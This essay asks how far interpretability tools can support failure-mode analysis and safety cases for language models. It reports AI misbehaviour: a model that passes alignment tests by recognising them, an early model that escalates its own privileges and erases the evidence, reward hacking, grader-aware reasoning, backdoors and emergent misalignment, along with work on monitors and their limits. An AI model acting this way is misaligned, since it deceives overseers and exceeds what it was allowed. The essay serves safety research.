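Subcomponent c measures how strongly its input matches the pattern v_c and writes that amount of the direction u_c. Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss, which makes the sum exact. On each token, the second network gives every subcomponent an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each subcomponent by a number m_c between g_c and 1 and compare the output with the original. A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay, while one with importance 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. The loss is

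loss = β₁ × (change in output, worst m) + β₂ × (change in output, random m) + β₃ × (total importance) + β₄ × (frequency penalty) + β₅ × ‖Δ‖²

The first term, new in this version, uses a search for the most damaging values of m. The frequency penalty, also new, encourages the method to break up subcomponents that matter on many tokens.

If two subcomponents can each back up the other, the first term makes the method give at least one of them an importance above 0, because otherwise the search would remove both and the loss would rise. But the third term penalises importance, so the method may mark only one as important, and the other could still go unnoticed.

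### How good the division is

The model has 67 million parameters in four layers. Its decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which 205 matter on an average token. With the five failure modes listed earlier, a worksheet would need about 50,000 rows for the whole model and 1,000 for an average token. The subcomponents include parts of attention, which neuron counts omit, and these often span several attention heads. For example, several heads in one layer attend to recent tokens, and when Bushnaq and colleagues removed a single subcomponent, this attention fell sharply in all of them. A worksheet based on heads would have split that one function across several rows.

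Coverage looks almost perfect by one measure and poor by another. Removing Δ raises the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. But keeping only the subcomponents marked as important on each token raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which is about the loss the original model had after 8 to 12% of its training.

The supposedly unimportant subcomponents can also severely disrupt the model's output in combination. A 20-step search for the worst combination produced a divergence of 0.83 from the model's normal output, and a 320-step search produced 40.2. Setting every weight matrix to zero produced 67.2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because such combinations exploit faint interference that almost never matters in practice. That is a reasonable argument for accidental faults, but whether the analysis lists a subcomponent as "unimportant"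 still depends on how long someone searched for harmful combinations.

A search that doesn't test for damaging combinations can miss subcomponents, as the prompt "The princess lost" shows. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. The researchers first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would predict "her", without that test. They found six, which carry the information that a princess is female and that a pronoun may follow the verb. On their own, these six predict "her" with a probability of 0.895. But when a second search could switch on any combination of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the researchers included this worst-case test in the original search, the set grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability held up at 0.443.

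The six are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words. A failure analysis has to include the subcomponents that do, since a wrong answer may come from one of them failing. Some single failures are easy to record. For example, removing one attention subcomponent from the full model changed its top answer to "his". Combinations are harder to cover, because the 150 subcomponents form 11,175 pairs on this one short prompt.

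The results on identity are better than for SAEs. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, about 6,500 to 7,000 were in regular use each time, while the number of active transcoder features grew with the dictionary. A subcomponent that was too narrow would spoil the output on other inputs whenever the random test left it switched on, so training doesn't favor it. The analyst therefore no longer decides the number of subcomponents in use. A stable count doesn't show that the same subcomponents return. Showing that would require a comparison between seeds like the one Paulo and Belrose made for SAEs.

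Existence and traceability remain partly open. One of the six subcomponents for "her" responds to female names but also to unrelated scientific text, so it would need two entries in the function column. To test whether they could predict the effect of changing a part, the researchers took a subcomponent active at the start of emoticons and made it write the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, as intended. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a task that suited their method. They still trace effects through several layers with attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time and have the limits described earlier.

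The method doesn't ensure that failures start in one or a few subcomponents, so localization is as uncertain as before. Scale is another obstacle. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen it uses 36,864 components with about 32 active at a time, so few that they probably cover only a small part of the model. A post by the developers of the 2026 method, also called *Interpreting language model parameters*, describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A worksheet for a current product would test that claim hard, since a model with 67 million parameters is about half the size of GPT-2 small.

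### A contract for separable parts

Neither approach says how good a division has to be before someone can rely on it. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a pass mark for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. They build one part for each class by switching off units of the original network, and the class whose part gives the highest score wins. A network passes if its parts meet three conditions:

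1. **Agreement.** The combined parts disagree with the original on at most 10% of inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change could alter the answer. In practice, these are the 20% of test inputs on which the original's top two scores are closest.
2. **Limited overlap.** For any two parts, the number of units in both, divided by the number in either, is at most 0.5.
3. **Smaller size.** Each part has at most 70% of the original's units.

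The first condition is stricter than ordinary accuracy because it focuses on the inputs that are easiest to get wrong. The other two rule out trivial solutions. One standard pruning method matched the original network on all but 1% of the boundary inputs, but it had produced nearly the same network 14 times, with the overlap between parts reaching 0.99.

Lee and colleagues say in their abstract that language transformers "largely preserve" the original model's behaviour and that vision models frequently fail. The evidence is more limited than this suggests. They tested BERT-small, a small language model, on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics and news stories into four, and they tested two image classifiers on small photographs. Only one of these four cases passed.

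| Classifier | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, encyclopedia entries | 5% | 0.36 | Pass |
| BERT-small, news | 21% | 0.40 | Fail |
| ResNet-34, photographs | Over the limit | Within the limit | Fail |
| DeiT-small, photographs | Over the limit | Within the limit | Fail |

Lee and colleagues think the vision models share features across classes, so separating the parts destroys information they all need. The comparison uses one data set for vision and two for language, so the difference could also come from the tasks.

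Passing the overlap test shows that the parts are not copies of each other, but not that they specialise. Each part keeps half of the network. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of the network and together cover three quarters, giving an overlap of 0.33. That is below the limit of 0.5 and close to the measured 0.36. One of the 14 parts also disagreed with the original on 51% of boundary inputs when tested alone, but the whole passed because other parts compensated.

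The contract tests coverage near the boundary, where it matters most, and weakly checks existence. It doesn't guarantee identity. When Lee and colleagues started the search for parts from the sizes of the weights instead of from a uniform starting point, the largest overlap on the encyclopedia task rose from 0.36 to 0.92 and the network failed. Localization and traceability are outside the contract's scope because each part runs from input to answer and doesn't feed into another part.

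General-purpose models are far from this setting. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so one part per class would mean tens of thousands of parts, each perhaps half the size of the model. These would also be the wrong parts for a safety analysis, because refusals and harmful answers use many of the same words. A part for the token "her", for example, could not be used to predict whether the model will refuse a dangerous request.

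## What internal features can contribute without a complete parts list

An FMEA works forwards, from a part that could fail to the harm that would follow. Engineers also work backwards. Accident investigators start from the damage and look for its cause, and designers using fault tree analysis start from a harm they want to prevent and look for what could produce it. Working backwards depends much less on the five premises, so internal features can help even though nobody has a complete list of a network's parts.

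For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper that other researchers wrote. To explain the error, Lindsey and colleagues needed a few features whose roles on that prompt they could describe, and an experiment in which suppressing those features changed the answer. The explanation didn't depend on whether a second dictionary would contain the same features, whether this one covered the rest of the model, or whether other failures also start in a few units. The researchers also didn't have to predict the effect of suppression from the connections between features, because they could run the model and observe it.

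Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave insight into about a quarter of prompts, which is far too few for a parts list. But an investigator with five examples of the same failure would have a 76% chance of understanding at least one, if the chances are independent. If all five graphs are useless, the investigator knows that the cause is still missing, whereas a worksheet doesn't show which parts the analyst left out.

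The price is that backward analysis covers only failures that someone has observed or imagined. It can still fill in parts of a worksheet whose items are the functions of the whole model:

| Column | What internal features can add | What the analyst still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Suggestions for behaviours that nobody had listed | Whether the model really behaves that way |
| Cause | Leads on why a known failure happened | Whether removing the suspected cause prevents the failure |
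| Detection | Monitors that read activations while the model runs | How many failures they miss, and how many false alarms they raise |

### Finding the cause of a known failure

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Researchers investigated with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector h and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to produce the vector again. Training minimises

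loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

An SAE also aims to rebuild h, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an NLA uses ordinary English in place of a learned dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, after which the NLA explained 30 to 40% of the variance. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for texts that led to good reconstructions, and the share rose to between 60 and 80%.

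The researchers looked at five transcripts in which the model switched to a different language. In all of them, the NLA's texts mentioned the new language well before the model wrote any of it. In the Russian case, the texts suggested that the model had fixated on the user really being a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when they changed the drink to champagne. This led them to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

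The fault therefore belongs in the data-preparation row of a process FMEA, and an assessor can inspect the defective examples without trusting the NLA. The researchers checked other cases from their audits by steering the model or drawing attribution graphs.

It also helps to compare a faulty model with an earlier version that works. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training and found several "misaligned persona" features. The one that most strongly controlled the behaviour, which they called the toxic persona feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing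 it improved a misaligned one. The team could also use it to predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

An analyst working forwards could have listed this feature in the original model, but would also have had to predict that training on bad code would activate it in ordinary conversation. The effect surprised the researchers who discovered it.

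Sometimes it is unclear what a model was trying to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind give the example of a model that introduces a security flaw into monitoring code. The developer should raise the alarm if the model was scheming, but a routine repair may be enough if it was confused. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions a real case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The natural language autoencoder's texts described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

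Such readings need serious caution because NLAs seem poor at identifying causes, in the sense of things whose removal would have changed the outcome. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a 31st with the square beside a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A second language model then tried to determine from the NLA's text alone whether the square had caused the error. Its score stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and none of their improvements to the method raised it much. They also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An NLA can therefore suggest an entry for the cause column,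 but the analyst has to confirm it by changing the prompt, the activations or the training data.

### When the explanation is wrong

NLA outputs also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when a text is about a historical dynasty, the output can include a false claim that the text names a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur on several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for themes and repeated claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by using a language model to reward true statements and penalise false ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the outputs became vague.

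More training doesn't fix the problem, because the objective only rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, and repeating the passage the model was reading is one way to produce such text. On two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, scores rose early and then declined while the reconstructions kept improving. They attribute this to details useful for reconstruction replacing details useful to an auditor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which verbalizers and reconstructors trained together developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. This happened in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answers.

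The texts have some connection to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a carrot with a "starving rabbit", and the NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote that text to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it succeeded only about half the time.

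### Suggesting rows that nobody had listed

For this purpose, a false lead does little harm beyond wasting an analyst's time, while a true one can reveal a hazard that output tests would miss. In 2025, Anthropic's standard alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a post by the DeepMind team, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. A worksheet should therefore have a row for a model that behaves better in tests than in use, and analysts should not treat the 0% result as evidence that the other rows are safe.

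Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for the same awareness in Opus 4.6 when the model didn't mention it. Nobody can check the NLA's output against the model's real beliefs, so they checked whether it varied as expected. The output indicated awareness more often on test transcripts than on conversations with real users, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs also showed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about how a grader would score it, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading.

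A stricter test is to hide a known flaw in a model and see whether an auditor finds it. On a benchmark using a deliberately misaligned model, automated auditors with an NLA found the root cause more often than auditors without one. Those with an NLA could succeed without seeing the training data that caused the flaw.

Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for the same purpose in their second post, from November 2026. They tested this on open models fine-tuned to have a backdoor, emergent misalignment, or a trait acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Comparing each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also built methods that search for it in the weights.

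They also applied the approach to unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some seem to work like a backdoor. An analyst who had listed unlearning as a safety device would have to add the return of the knowledge as a failure mode.

### Monitors as detection controls

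The risk priority number, the product of scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, gives a rough idea of how much a monitor helps. Many companies score each from 1 to 10. A failure with scores of 9, 4 and 8 has a priority of 288. If a monitor reduces the detection score from 8 to 3, the priority falls to 108, although the failure is as severe and as likely as before.

A monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies the failure, even if the signal doesn't come from the faulty part and the analyst doesn't know what the rest of the network is doing. The linear probe that beat SAE features at spotting harmful requests was a monitor of this kind. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools,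 says the probes work in real time.

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to use as detectors by looking at the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the words they promote. These neurons generally found harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons need no labelled examples, so an analyst could set up a detector as soon as someone thinks of a new hazard, then replace it with a trained probe once there is enough data.

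Compute limits what a monitor can read. Probes reuse activations the model has already computed, so the DeepMind researchers suggest them as a first layer that passes suspicious cases on to slower checks. An NLA takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. Averaging over 64 tokens preserves a signal present on all of them but reduces a signal present on only one to a sixty-fourth of its strength. In their tests, wider windows made it easier to catch a model inventing a record, up to the length of the invented passage, but harder to recover a secret word that showed up mainly at one point.

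Activations may also become a more important source of warnings because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Detecting a fault doesn't provide a way to stop it. Anthropic showed that simple probes can detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a probe direction built from the same questions as Anthropic's. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger did better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

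### Researchers disagree about aiming for a full account

These uses have changed what some of the largest interpretability teams work on. In 2025 the DeepMind team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and concluded that they would have learned more by measuring success on practical tasks than by improving reconstruction and sparsity. They now pick a task that stands in for a real safety problem and try the simplest method first. They think interpretability is good at producing insights but "weak at being complete or precise". An FMEA parts list must be both complete and precise. The team does not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with time.

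Anthropic's team has likewise shifted away from full decomposition, which Lindsey attributes mainly to urgency. Models' reasoning is becoming less readable, and Claude and other models have been involved in incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, that developers need to investigate and explain publicly. The shift leaves fewer people working on full decomposition, but it doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible.

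Cammarata thinks the prospects for a full account are much better than the field feared. If neurons are already legible, researchers can study the network directly, and AI agents can run large numbers of experiments. The full account may be too long for an assessor to read, given inneratom-ai's count of the neurons behind each prediction, but machines might still be able to check it.

Others have long thought that mechanisms are the wrong level of analysis. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that complex systems can't be explained by reducing them to their smallest parts, and that researchers should start from high-level representations spread across the network. For an FMEA, that would mean listing functions and broad properties instead of neurons or circuits. The persona study partly supports this view. The important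 factor was a general character trait, but the researchers found it by searching a dictionary of features.

The pragmatic approach also has critics. In a comment under the DeepMind post, one researcher objects that the most important scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements. A developer who has to decide about a release next month can't wait for this to be settled and needs to know how useful evidence from inside a model is now.

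### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between using interpretability in a safety case only to detect misalignment and using it as a mitigation, to remove misalignment. Detection needs separate evidence of its accuracy, for example from a red team, a group that tries to defeat the method. For mitigation, developers would also have to show that the change removes the problem and does not merely conceal it, and most of the unlearning methods seem to fall short of this.

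The present evidence better supports narrow claims, for example that a certain defect in the training data caused the language switching, or that a monitor catches a measured share of a known kind of attack. The DeepMind researchers describe their aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

How much a clean search should reassure anyone depends on its chance of finding a problem that is there. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find such a goal 60% of the time and finds nothing, the probability falls to

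(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 4.3%

If the search would find it 95% of the time, the same result lowers the probability to about 0.6%. Nobody knows which of these figures is closer for a feature dictionary. The dictionary might have no feature for the goal, split it among several features, or have one with a misleading label.

AISI argues that finding no flaws counts as evidence only with a positive argument that the search is reliable. One way to make that argument is to plant flaws in models and see how many the auditors find. Even finding all 20 of 20 planted flaws would show, with 95% confidence, only that the method finds at least 86% of flaws like those. A real flaw may be harder to find than a planted one, particularly if it arose gradually in training.

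Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a further objection from safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they criticise AI safety cases that count a model as safe because its developer found no problems before release. Aircraft, by comparison, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. On this view, the language-switching case is more valuable than a clean scan because it led from a symptom back to a correctable step in development. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a worksheet full of named features could easily encourage it.

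### Keeping the worksheet up to date

Feakins and colleagues also stress that a safety case has to last from the start of development until the system is retired. If a manufacturer changes one resistor, an engineer can use the drawings to find the affected rows of the FMEA table. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a network a little, but engineers have no drawing they can use to find the rows that are now wrong.

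The tools can also go out of date when a model is fine-tuned. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy than the model the verbalizer was trained for, and that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a natural language autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned copies, and that reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model in the study. This is encouraging for small updates, but the products that most need a worksheet tend to use large models.

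Neurons have an advantage here because fine-tuning leaves them in place, so neuron 2,760 in a given layer is the same item in the next version. Shone and Dunlap also conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. An analyst could therefore keep many entries in the worksheet's function column. But the effects need new tests, because chat training can give an old mechanism control over refusals, as Ferrando and colleagues found. A model trained from scratch has new neurons and needs a new worksheet.

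An update would take the least work if it covered only what changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* tries this by applying an NLA to the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. For most of the models trained to conceal a secret word, the resulting text revealed the word. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than a baseline that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing comparison methods. A developer who relied on it to decide which rows to redo would therefore miss some changes, and would still have to repeat the tests for the most severe failures at every release.
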